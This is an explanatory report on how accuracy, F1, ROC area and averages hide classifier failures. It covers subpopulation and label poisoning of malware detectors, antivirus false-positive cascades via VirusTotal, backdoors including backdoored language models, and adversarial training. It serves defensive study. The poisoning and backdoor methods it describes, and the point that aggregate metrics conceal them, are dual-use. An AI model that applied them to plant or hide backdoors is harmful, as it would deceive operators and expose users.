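A small change in accuracy is also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an operator tests the old and new models on separate random samples and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (5% significance). The usual approximation for the number of items needed per model is

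n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the update. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many items.

| Failure | Measure | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Malware family missed | Recall | 470 malicious items |
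| Malware family missed | Accuracy, real prevalence | 7.4 million random items |
| Benign subgroup blocked | FPR | 2,200 legitimate items |
| Benign subgroup blocked | Accuracy, balanced set | 65,000 items, half of them malicious |

The 7.4 million random items would include about 7,400 malicious ones, far more than the 470 that suffice for recall. Accuracy needs so many because it mixes the few additional misses with random variation in false alarms. But an operator with no other source of malware would still have to label about 470,000 random items to find 470 malicious ones. For the blocked benign subgroup, accuracy on random traffic detects the failure about as well as the FPR does, because nearly all of that traffic is legitimate.

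Label errors can also hide the failure in accuracy, because the missed family changes about one decision in 21,000 and few security datasets have labels that reliable. The formula also assumes independent items. Files from one malware family are often very similar, so 470 files from a handful of families provide less information than 470 unrelated ones. Running both models on the same items can greatly reduce the number of items needed, because only those on which the models disagree affect the comparison.

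It is hard to know which family is affected, but testing that family directly takes very few files. If the classifier still caught 95% of the family, the chance of its missing three independently chosen members in a row would be about 1 in 8,000.

### What F1 reveals and hides

F1 ignores true negatives, so a huge number of easy, legitimate items can't prop it up as they do accuracy. In terms of the counts in the confusion matrix,

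F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At real prevalence, F1 falls from 0.644 to 0.239 when the classifier blocks the benign subgroup, but by only 0.022 when it misses the family.

Arp and colleagues found a clearer case of a problem that showed up much more in F1 than in accuracy. Besides the DREBIN detector described in the first section, they tested an Android malware detector that used the OPSEQS feature set. When the malicious apps came from Google's store instead of Chinese markets, its accuracy fell only from 0.972 to 0.948, but its F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.722. Precision fell from 0.822 to 0.713, and recall fell from 0.883 to 0.734. Someone looking only at F1 would have seen that there was a problem, but not whether misses, false alarms or both had caused it.

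An improvement elsewhere can hide even that signal. Suppose the update that stops detecting the malware family also reduces false alarms from 999 to 899, perhaps because the operator added new examples of legitimate software. F1 stays at 0.644, and accuracy rises slightly, from 99.895% to 99.900%. An operator who checked only these two metrics would have reason to release the update, even though it misses the entire family.

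F1 also depends on prevalence, so it barely changes on the balanced set when the update blocks the benign subgroup. For test sets with too many positives, Arp and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts to measure how closely decisions follow the true labels. MCC doesn't help much here, because the same update lowers it only from 0.950 to 0.945 on the balanced set, compared with 0.680 to 0.359 at real prevalence.

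### What the ROC area reveals and hides

The area under the ROC curve depends on ranking, so it can reveal that a malware family's scores have moved towards those of legitimate items. It is also an average of the areas for each family against all the legitimate items, weighted by the family's share of the malware.

In the bell-curve example from the second section, an update lowered one family's mean score from 4 to 1, and the classifier then missed 98% of that family, which made up 5% of the malware. The ROC area fell only from 0.998 to 0.986. If the update had lowered the family's mean score only to 2, the classifier would still have missed 86% of the family, and the ROC area would have been 0.994. A benign subgroup that makes up 0.5% of legitimate items can lower the area by at most 0.005, even if all of its items score above every piece of malware.

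Real detectors with nearly equal ROC areas can also perform very differently at the thresholds that matter. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerable source code, with a much simpler linear classifier. VulDeePecker had an ROC area of 0.984 and the linear classifier had one of 0.986. But at an FPR of 2.9%, VulDeePecker found 81.8% of the vulnerable code and the linear classifier found 96.3%, so VulDeePecker missed about five times as much.

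In another comparison, the network intrusion detector Kitsune had an area under the ROC curve of 0.968, and a simple rule based on the number of packets had 0.998. At an FPR of 0.1%, Kitsune missed 11.8% of the malicious traffic and the rule missed 0.4%. The rule worked because the attack in that recording was unusually conspicuous, and Arp and colleagues don't recommend it for general use.

### What macro-averages reveal and hide

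A macro-average is the plain mean of a measure calculated separately for each class. With two classes, malicious and benign, averaging the share of each class that is classified correctly gives the balanced accuracy from the first section. It falls by 2.4 points when the classifier misses the family, much more than ordinary accuracy does at real prevalence. Macro-averaged F1 is less useful here because the benign class has an F1 above 0.999 before and after the update, and including it halves the drop from 0.022 to 0.011.

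An operator can spot such a failure more easily by averaging recall over malware families (a macro-average). If a family makes up 0.1% of the malware, missing it lowers overall recall by less than 0.1 points but lowers an average over 20 families by 4.75 points. The drop shrinks as the number of families grows, and would be 0.4 points with the 234 families in the single-program malware study by Shapira and colleagues. Arp and colleagues also warn that common averaging methods can overstate or understate small classes. A macro-average can only separate groups that someone has labelled.

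Song and colleagues tested how much equal weighting can hide in backdoor repair, a type of update in which an operator modifies a compromised model to remove its backdoor, usually with a small set of trusted data. Researchers generally judge a repair by how often the backdoor still works and how accurate the model is on ordinary items. The team used six repair methods against three kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. From each method's candidate models, they chose the most accurate one in which the backdoor worked at most 10% of the time, and only then looked at individual classes.

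CIFAR-100, one of the datasets tested, has the same number of test images in each of its 100 classes, so ordinary accuracy on it is already a macro-average. In one case, the repair reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. In another case, overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points while one class lost 52.

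Some of the smaller losses in the study may be noise. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. If a class has an accuracy of about 70%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the largest of 100 such losses would be around 16 points. Testing both models on the same images should reduce this noise. Chance may therefore partly explain a worst-class loss of 10 points, but it is not a plausible explanation for a loss of 52.

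The damage was also hard to predict. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the backdoor's target class was never the one that lost most. Different repair methods mostly harmed different classes, with a median overlap of only 22% between their lists of badly affected classes. An operator who watched only the classes harmed by an earlier repair would miss many of the new losses. Song and colleagues propose reporting the largest loss in any class and the average loss among the worst fifth of classes alongside overall accuracy. Calculating these for a security classifier that outputs only "malicious" or "benign" would require labels for malicious families and kinds of legitimate item.

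### Attacks that target a subgroup

Averages hide accidental failures, and attackers can exploit this. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks meant to make a model fail on one subgroup of ordinary items. Unlike backdoor attacks, these don't require a trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything after training. They also affect new members of the subgroup that the attacker has never seen, not just one chosen item.

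They measure success by two quantities. Target damage is the increase in the error rate within the subgroup, and collateral damage is the increase outside it. If the subgroup's share of the test set is w,

loss of accuracy = w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues defined subgroups either by known characteristics, such as age and race in photographs of faces, or by grouping items that a neural network represented in similar ways. The second method usually produced subgroups that were easier to attack. The attacker could add training examples but couldn't see or change the existing ones. The attacker also had a separate dataset of the same kind and, in most tests, knew the design of the victim's model. The basic attack added mislabelled examples that resembled members of the targeted subgroup.

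On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, adding 126 poisoned examples to 25,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one subgroup by 74 points. In a face dataset with 7,000 training images, 29 poisoned examples raised it by 50 points. Both poisoning rates are about half a percent or less. Movie reviews were harder to attack. When the number of poisoned reviews equalled the size of the subgroup, the five worst-affected subgroups lost an average of 12.9 points of accuracy. Doubling the number of poisoned reviews increased the average loss to 30.3 points.

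Larger models were generally more vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues suspect this is because larger models learn more specific rules for each subgroup. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that large neural networks can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse at ordinary items.

The attack was sometimes visible in overall accuracy. For the five worst-affected CIFAR-10 subgroups, target damage averaged 61.6 points when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as the subgroup contained. Each subgroup was only about 0.7% of the data, so this lowered overall accuracy by less than half a point. Collateral damage, the loss on items the attacker hadn't meant to affect, averaged 1.3 points and made up about three quarters of the visible loss. A more precise attack would therefore have been harder to notice.

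These are also some of the attack's best results, because the paper reports the one, five or ten most damaged subgroups out of about 100. Ranking subgroups by their test results also inflates the figures, since some rank high partly by chance. When the attacker chose the subgroups using a different kind of neural network from the victim's, average target damage for the top five on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points. None of the datasets concerned security, so the results don't show how easily someone could hide a malware family this way. Later papers, including *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and *Fragile Giants* (2024), investigate why some subgroups and models are more susceptible than others.

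Jagielski and colleagues also prove that poisoning can't be prevented for learning methods that label each subgroup using only the training examples from that subgroup. If an attacker adds as many mislabelled examples to a subgroup as it has genuine ones, the method can't determine from the data which are genuine. With n training examples in k subgroups, the smallest subgroup has at most n/k members, so attacking it takes at most n/k poisoned examples. For 10,000 training examples and 100 subgroups, that is at most 100.

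The proof doesn't cover every model used in practice. In many, subgroups influence one another, and no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments, even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one. The proof also excludes human help. A carefully labelled validation set could show which examples to trust, but only if it included the subgroup under attack.

Automatic defences gave uneven results. TRIM, which removes training examples that the model fits poorly, reduced target damage in one subgroup from 48 points to below zero, but in another, damage rose from 24 points to 26. Such methods are designed to protect overall accuracy, which an attack on a small subgroup hardly affects.

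### Why backdoor studies report two numbers

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes items carrying a backdoor's trigger as a subgroup that the attacker has constructed. A clean test set contains none of these items, so the model could misclassify all of them without losing any accuracy on that set, however large the set is.

This is why researchers report the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary test items. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) explains that clean accuracy reflects how well the backdoor stays hidden, while the attack success rate reflects how strong it is. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends reporting how much an attack or defence changes clean performance, since a clean accuracy of 88% means little without the original model's accuracy.

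Judging an attack requires both its success rate and the model's clean accuracy. A model that gives the attacker's chosen answer to every item has a perfect attack success rate, but it is useless for ordinary work. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that its owner would notice. Khilar's backdoored language models have the combination an attacker wants, with an attack success rate near 100% on questions with a trigger phrase and a clean accuracy of about 88%, roughly what it was without the backdoor.

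Overall accuracy and the error rate on items with the trigger can mislead even when reported together. Dahme also tried a version of the truck attack with a trigger, and the model mistook 94.87% of trucks carrying it for cars. It made the same mistake with 94.87% of trucks that didn't carry it, so the trigger had no effect and the attack was ordinary mislabelling. Overall accuracy was 87.44%, so a report containing only the usual two numbers would have made the attack look like a successful backdoor. Measuring the same error on items of the same class without the trigger shows whether the trigger caused it.

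The pair is also mainly a tool for researchers, who planted the trigger and know what it is. An operator who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't calculate the attack success rate. Even a low rate after a repair doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors that seemed to have been removed came back quickly or could be reactivated.

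### How common misleading evaluations are

Arp and colleagues' survey suggests that security researchers often rely on evaluations that could hide such failures. The survey covered 30 papers and found at least three of ten kinds of error in each. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The most common error was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. It at least partly affected 90% of the papers. An unrepresentative test set gives subgroups the wrong weights, so the overall accuracy can be misleading even if the accuracy measured for each subgroup is correct.

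Of the papers' authors who answered a follow-up survey, 62% thought that unsuitable performance measures were easy to avoid, but only 46% thought the same of the base-rate fallacy. These percentages are only a rough guide to the field because the 30 papers were chosen as prominent examples, not at random. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises researchers to read the list of errors before they design an experiment.

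*Chasing Shadows* (2025), by Evertz, Risse and colleagues including Arp, is a similar review of 72 papers on language models and security published in 2023 and 2024. It covers nine errors that language models have introduced or made more important, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. The two reviews cover different errors, so their results don't show whether research practice has improved.

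One of the errors is data leakage, where test items end up in the training data. When Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of a test set into a model's training, its F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. An operator who retrains on recent traffic and tests on some of the same items could see a similar rise, which is larger than the 0.022 drop in F1 from missing an entire malware family in the million-item example.

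## Has poisoning shifted the errors of real security products?

Attackers have made real antivirus products block legitimate software by supplying altered copies of it. Kaspersky Lab described a case from 2012, and Microsoft one from 2013. Neither company published its false positive rate from before and after, so the size of the change is unknown. There is much less public evidence that poisoning has made a real product miss malware or spam. Misses may attract less attention, because customers complain when an antivirus program disables their printer but often never learn about malware it has missed.

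Some of the systems involved stored malicious files for comparison or automatically wrote signatures, which are patterns to look for in other files. Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, these systems did not learn from labelled examples. The attacks still worked like poisoning because the attacker's files changed what the product flagged after an update.

### How one wrong verdict spreads

Antivirus companies need labels for far more files than their staff can examine, so many consult one another's verdicts. They often do this through VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines and shares the results with security companies. According to Reuters, companies also license one another's engines and exchange malware samples. If one company wrongly labels a harmless file malicious, others may copy the label, and each copy makes the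 label look better supported.

Product tests used to encourage vendors to copy each other's detections. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research blog Securelist, explains that magazines liked cheap tests with huge numbers of files, sometimes a million. Testers could check only some of these files properly and labelled the rest partly by how other engines had classified them. If several engines wrongly flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly let it through appeared to have missed malware. Copying a competitor's false alarm could therefore raise a product's measured recall.

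Researchers who build malware datasets rely on the same verdicts. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) found 93 papers from 2008 to 2018 that described their method for turning VirusTotal results into labels. In 50 of them, one malicious verdict was enough to label a file malware. Under this rule, a false alarm from any engine mislabels the file. If 65 engines each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of legitimate files, 6.5% of them would be labeled malware.

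The rule also produces unstable labels. Zhu and colleagues scanned 14,423 Windows files with 65 engines every day for over a year. When one verdict was enough to label a file malware, 41.6% of the files were labeled malware on some days and benign on others, compared with 3.1% when two were required.

A higher threshold protects less well against shared mistakes, because the engines don't judge files independently. Six of them, including BitDefender and ESET, had almost identical records, with any two agreeing nearly perfectly on about 98% of the files. If a dataset builder requires five malicious verdicts, a single error could produce all five. Other engines, such as F-Secure and Comodo, often changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. The timing suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since two companies can react separately to the same new information.

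Engines can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Zhu and colleagues made 80 versions of two harmless programs using tools that hide how a program works. Malware authors use these tools, as do software companies that want to protect their code. About three quarters of the engines flagged some of the 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 ordinary harmless programs.

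### Tests with harmless files

In October 2009, a German computer magazine presented a test of how verdicts spread between antivirus engines. It had created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the test with more files and showed the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely detected files, with up to 14 companies flagging the same one. Kaspersky Lab acknowledged that some of those companies' products had probably judged the files suspicious on their own. The other ten files could have shown how often this happened, but Securelist gives no result for them,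 so the share of copied verdicts is unknown.

The demonstration was controversial, but competitors largely accepted its conclusion. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst at Kaspersky Lab and a researcher at its rival ESET wrote that false alarms pass from one vendor to the next and can seriously bias comparative tests. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operator had never endorsed using it to check samples.

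A log from Panda Security, another antivirus company, is better evidence of copying. In March 2010, Panda released a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its servers. Panda's product flagged the file on purpose. On 20 March, Kaspersky Lab's engine flagged it as Bredolab, which is real malware unrelated to the file. By 15 May, according to Panda's *Automated false positives*, 22 more engines had flagged it, 14 of them under the name Bredolab. If an engine had flagged the file only because it was unfamiliar, there would have been no reason to use that name. Some of the engines belonged to the same company or may have shared technology, so there were probably fewer than 14 separate decisions to copy. Kaspersky Lab had removed its detection by early June.

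### Doctored copies of popular software

These test files did little harm because hardly anyone needed them. But in November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products began to flag software that many people used, namely the Steam gaming program, a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru, and QQ, from the Chinese company Tencent. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that, for several months, someone had been submitting slightly altered copies of these programs, with malicious code added, through VirusTotal and similar channels. He said Kaspersky Lab's systems had judged several dozen of these copies malicious and stored them. When new versions of the real programs came out, the systems flagged them because they closely resembled the stored copies.

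As in the attack on SpamBayes, the labels were defensible, and the harm came from what the altered files shared with legitimate ones. The false alarms began only when the legitimate software changed, so a test on the older versions, run when the altered files arrived, might have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft had a similar failure on 7 March 2013, when its products flagged an installer for a Brother printer, a service program from Epson and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder (2013) wrote in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They traced it to hundreds of altered clean files that had reached Microsoft's automated systems a day earlier. The files contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. The systems classified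 the files as malware and produced detections that also matched the genuine software.

An ordinary FPR counts each file once, so three false positives would barely raise it. The damage was large because so many customers had one of the three files on their computers.

Later that year, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reported that about 300 altered clean files had appeared between 6 March and 12 April. About 2,000 junk files followed from 29 April, apparently meant to find weaknesses in the signatures. Microsoft had never seen any of these files on customers' computers, but many antivirus companies passed them on and created detections for them. The junk files nearly caused another false alarm at Microsoft. That August, two of the files turned up in a test set at AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Products score better on test sets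 like this if they flag worthless files, as they had in the magazine tests.

Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, told Reuters that his company had also found many altered network drivers. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, described roughly four waves of bad samples a year for about four years, the last in early 2013. He said the problem ended after AVG added filters and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters that the total damage was hard to assess because antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons, and companies catch many of them after only a few customers are affected.

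Antivirus companies and some other software companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, during the conference for which Jia and Batchelder had prepared their talk. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the two main theories were that another antivirus company had made the files and that a powerful attacker was learning how to adjust malware so that the main products would miss it. The participants did not identify a culprit. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for one, because he thought it more important to fix the weakness that all the companies shared.

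Microsoft's systems began to look for altered clean files and to use only narrower signatures for them, which are less likely to match the genuine software. Narrow signatures also catch fewer new variants of real malware, so using them for every file would probably lower recall. Microsoft also wanted companies to state where they got the samples they shared. In 2015, VirusTotal started collecting information from large software makers about legitimate files so that it could mark probable false alarms before other companies copied them. In SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, said the spread of false alarms had fallen considerably over the previous year or two.

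### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly doctoring files to make competitors' products raise false alarms. They said the sabotage went on intermittently for more than ten years, mainly between 2009 and 2013, and that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software, and that the sabotage increased after the company's public complaints about copying achieved little.

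Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It described the 2010 test, which it had made public, as a single experiment with harmless files, and noted that the 2012 attack had affected its own products. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the story contained no evidence.

The accusation remains unproven. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. Liam O'Murchu, a manager at Symantec, wrote that his company had investigated the attacks and that Kaspersky Lab was not among its suspects. Before the accusation, Vlcek had told Reuters that he suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Four antivirus companies reported finding the doctored files, but nobody has publicly established who made them.

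Two weeks after the Reuters story, Brian Krebs's news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) published an interview with Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky Lab's Russian competitor Dr.Web. Sharov said that Dr.Web had also tested whether other companies copied verdicts, more than three years earlier. It had sent two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. The laboratory replied that seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web itself had never flagged the files. Sharov is the only source for this account, and some products may have flagged the modified files without copying another product's verdict.

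Sharov argued that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled in this way. The Microsoft incident casts doubt on that, because Microsoft's automated analysis classified the altered files as disguised malware. Such a company avoids copying other people's mistakes, but an attacker can still design a file to be misclassified by the company's own analysis.

### Attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter

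Google has described attacks with the opposite aim of making a filter miss spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is a one-sided label flip, like those in the laboratory tests on malware detectors. It would lower recall if enough of the false reports got into the training data. Bursztein gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether Gmail ever let more spam through as a result. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. An attacker would then need more accounts, though Bursztein also notes that criminals routinely trade them.

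### Poisoning through antivirus labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, measured the error rates missing from the company accounts. They studied malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus engines. In their attack, someone alters a file slightly so that the engines mislabel it. The altered file still looks almost the same as the original to a detector that judges the file as a whole, so after training on enough altered copies, the detector misclassifies the original too. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works. In the malware study described earlier, Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves, whereas these came from real antivirus products.

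The team used 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malware, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained eight detectors that relied on different kinds of information, such as raw bytes, program structure or an image made from the file. Labels for the altered files came from either Microsoft Defender alone or 13 engines together. With 13 engines, a file counted as malware if any engine flagged it, a rule also used in 50 of the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed.

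Under this rule, disguising malware is hard because the attacker has to fool all 13 engines, but getting a harmless file labeled malicious is much easier because fooling one is enough. Yang and colleagues found no effective way to make three of the engines flag harmless files, but a false detection by any of the other ten could still mislabel a file in the dataset.

The attacker wanted the detectors to miss 30 malware files and block 30 harmless files. Before the attack, the detectors classified all 60 correctly. The researchers then added between 5 and 100 poisoned copies of each file to the training set and retrained the detectors from scratch. The last two columns show the attack success rate, averaged over the eight detectors.

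| Copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

With 100 copies per target and 13-engine labels, the detectors misclassified the target in 442 of the 480 target-detector combinations (92.08%). They missed 96.66% of the targeted malware and blocked 87.50% of the targeted harmless files. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harmless files were harder to attack because misleading several engines at once required larger changes, which made the copies less like the originals.

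The 0.06% poisoning rate in the paper's abstract is for a single target. Attacking all 60 targets took about 6,000 poisoned files, an overall rate of 3.7% according to the paper, or about 3.4% based on the size of the training set. Both figures are well above the 1% in several of the earlier experiments, though an attacker with only one target needs far fewer poisoned files. In a separate single-target test, five poisoned copies made four of the eight detectors miss a WannaCry file. Under 13-engine labels, five copies also made six of the eight block the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 copies, both attacks succeeded against all eight detectors.

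Poisoning barely changed the detectors' overall scores. Their average F1 on the clean test set was 97.43% without poisoning and 97.37% with poisoning, using 13-engine labels and 60 targets. These figures are averages over all five poisoning rates, so they don't give a separate F1 for the heavily poisoned detectors that misclassified 92.08% of the targets.

Average F1 fell by at most 0.15 points in any version of the experiment. The largest drop occurred in the attack on the single WannaCry file with Defender labels. That attack used at most 100 poisoned files, about a sixtieth of the number used against all 60 targets, so the drop probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs more than damage from the poison. One detector's F1 was 0.54 points below its unpoisoned value in one version of the experiment and 0.62 points above it in another.

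F1 could hardly have revealed the attack. The 60 targets came from the test set of about 48,200 files, so they make up about 0.12% of it. Misclassifying all of them would by itself change accuracy, recall and the FPR by only about 0.12 percentage points each. But if one of the 30 blocked files were a common printer installer, the consequences could resemble those at Microsoft in 2013.

### Defences and a check on VirusTotal

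Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on the most heavily poisoned training sets. Five removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The sixth divided the training data into five parts and combined models trained on each part. Depending on the defence, the detectors still misclassified 82% to 87% of the targets with 13-engine labels and 89% to 93% with Defender labels. These are the printed averages, which differ by up to two points from the means of the eight detectors' results. In the best single result, one filter reduced the attack's success rate against an image-based detector from 100% to 55%.

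The filters removed five per cent of the training set, about 8,700 files, which was enough to have included all of the roughly 6,000 poisoned ones. They failed because they looked for files with unusual features or behaviour during training, and the poisoned files were close to normal ones in the features that the detectors used. The published results for the defences cover only the attacker's targets, so the effect of discarding thousands of legitimate training examples is unknown. It might include lower recall on rare malware families.

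To check whether the altered files would mislead a real labelling service, the team uploaded 30 harmless and 30 malicious ones to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9. Yang and colleagues note that many dataset builders treat a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it, so these files could easily enter a dataset with the wrong label. For the malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but nearly any rule in use would still label them as malware. The test is therefore evidence that the attack that causes false alarms would work on a real service, but the attack that causes misses has worked only in the laboratory, with 13 engines rather than the more than 70 on VirusTotal.

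The success rates also depend on every poisoned file reaching the training set with its wrong label. A careful dataset builder might check where files came from or limit near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues recommend such a limit because the attack uses many copies of the same file, but it would have to be strict, since five copies per target were enough for a 56% success rate. Rescanning files later could also help if the engines had corrected their verdicts by then, but 104 of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used only a single snapshot of VirusTotal's results.

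## Does honest retraining against attacks cost precision or recall?

When new attacks get past a classifier, its operator usually adds correctly labelled examples of them to the training data. This unpoisoned update normally makes the classifier better at catching those attacks, but it can also raise the false positive rate (FPR) or lower recall on ordinary malicious items that the old version caught. The size of these side effects depends mainly on whether the attackers' altered items still differ from legitimate ones in some way that the classifier can learn.

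### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the defender makes the attack samples and repeats these steps many times:

1. Take a batch of labelled training items.
2. For each item, search for a permitted change that makes the current model's error as large as possible. Security researchers usually change only the malicious items.
3. Keep the original labels, since altered malware is still malware.
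4. Adjust the model so that it classifies the altered items correctly, then start again with the adjusted model.

The search has to start afresh each time because an adjustment that blocks one disguise may leave the model open to another. In symbols, the defender looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average over the training items of

max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where x is an item, y is its label, δ is a permitted change and the loss measures how wrong the model f_θ is. For images, the rules usually limit how far each pixel may change. For malware, the altered program must still work. *DataSentinel* (2025) applies the same method to a language model that detects prompt injection. Its training alternates between finding injected prompts that evade the detector and fine-tuning the detector to catch them.

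### Why it can cost something

Disguised malware borrows features from legitimate software, so a model that learns to flag it may start treating those features as signs of malware, as SpamBayes treated ordinary words as signs of spam after the dictionary attack. The model may also stop relying on features that attackers can fake, even though they helped it catch undisguised malware.

A hypothetical detector illustrates the size of the effect. It gives each file one score for behaviour, which attackers can't fake, and one for appearance, which they can. Within each type of file, the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Legitimate files average 0 on both scores, ordinary malware averages 3 on both, and disguised malware averages 3 on behaviour but 0 on appearance.

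| What the detector uses | Recall, ordinary malware | Recall, disguised malware | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 88% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour only | 46% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour only, lower threshold | 88% | 88% | 3.2% |
| Either score, if very high | 62% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour and a new score that attackers can't fake | 70% | 70% | 0.1% |

Making a detector ignore appearance nearly triples its recall on disguised malware but halves it on ordinary malware. At the same false positive rate, this detector catches more malware overall only if at least 58% of the malware is disguised. Lowering its threshold restores the lost recall on ordinary malware but produces 32 times as many false alarms.

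The last row adds a new score on which malware, disguised or not, averages 2. This improves on the behaviour-only detector without extra false alarms. People who say that robustness always involves a trade-off tend to assume a fixed set of clues, while those who say that better data or design can avoid it are thinking of changes like this one. Even with the new score, recall on ordinary malware stays below the original 88%.

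### The trade-off in image classifiers

Most research on this trade-off has used images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises the early work. Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy can conflict inherently for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that predict the right answer but can be disrupted by small changes, much like the appearance score above. Later researchers found that additional unlabelled images could improve the trade-off.

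The loss of accuracy remains large in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models with that of normally trained models. Against models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest of four tests to 17.5 on the hardest. Only two adversarially trained models beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, and neither is a convincing exception because the first baseline came from a related architecture and the second used an older training recipe. The gap has narrowed over the years, and since the models date from 2018 to 2024, newer methods may do better.

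Some of the loss seems avoidable. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the training attacks on images that the model classified correctly but only narrowly. Weakening these attacks hardly affected robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images did reduce robustness. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images had apparently complicated the decision boundary while adding little robustness. The paper's training method improved both accuracy and robustness compared with other adversarial training methods, but this doesn't show that a robust model can match the clean accuracy of a normally trained one.

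*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training a model called ReBAT against stronger attacks raised its accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 50.70% to 51.09%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 82.05% to 78.82%. A different training method, RPAT++, reached 50.71% under attack and 82.76% on clean images, slightly better than the original ReBAT on both. The differences under attack are small enough that they could be noise.

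These accuracies don't translate directly into recall and FPR, because the attacker in the image tests can alter every image, whereas a malware author has no reason to disguise other people's legitimate software.

### Uneven losses across classes

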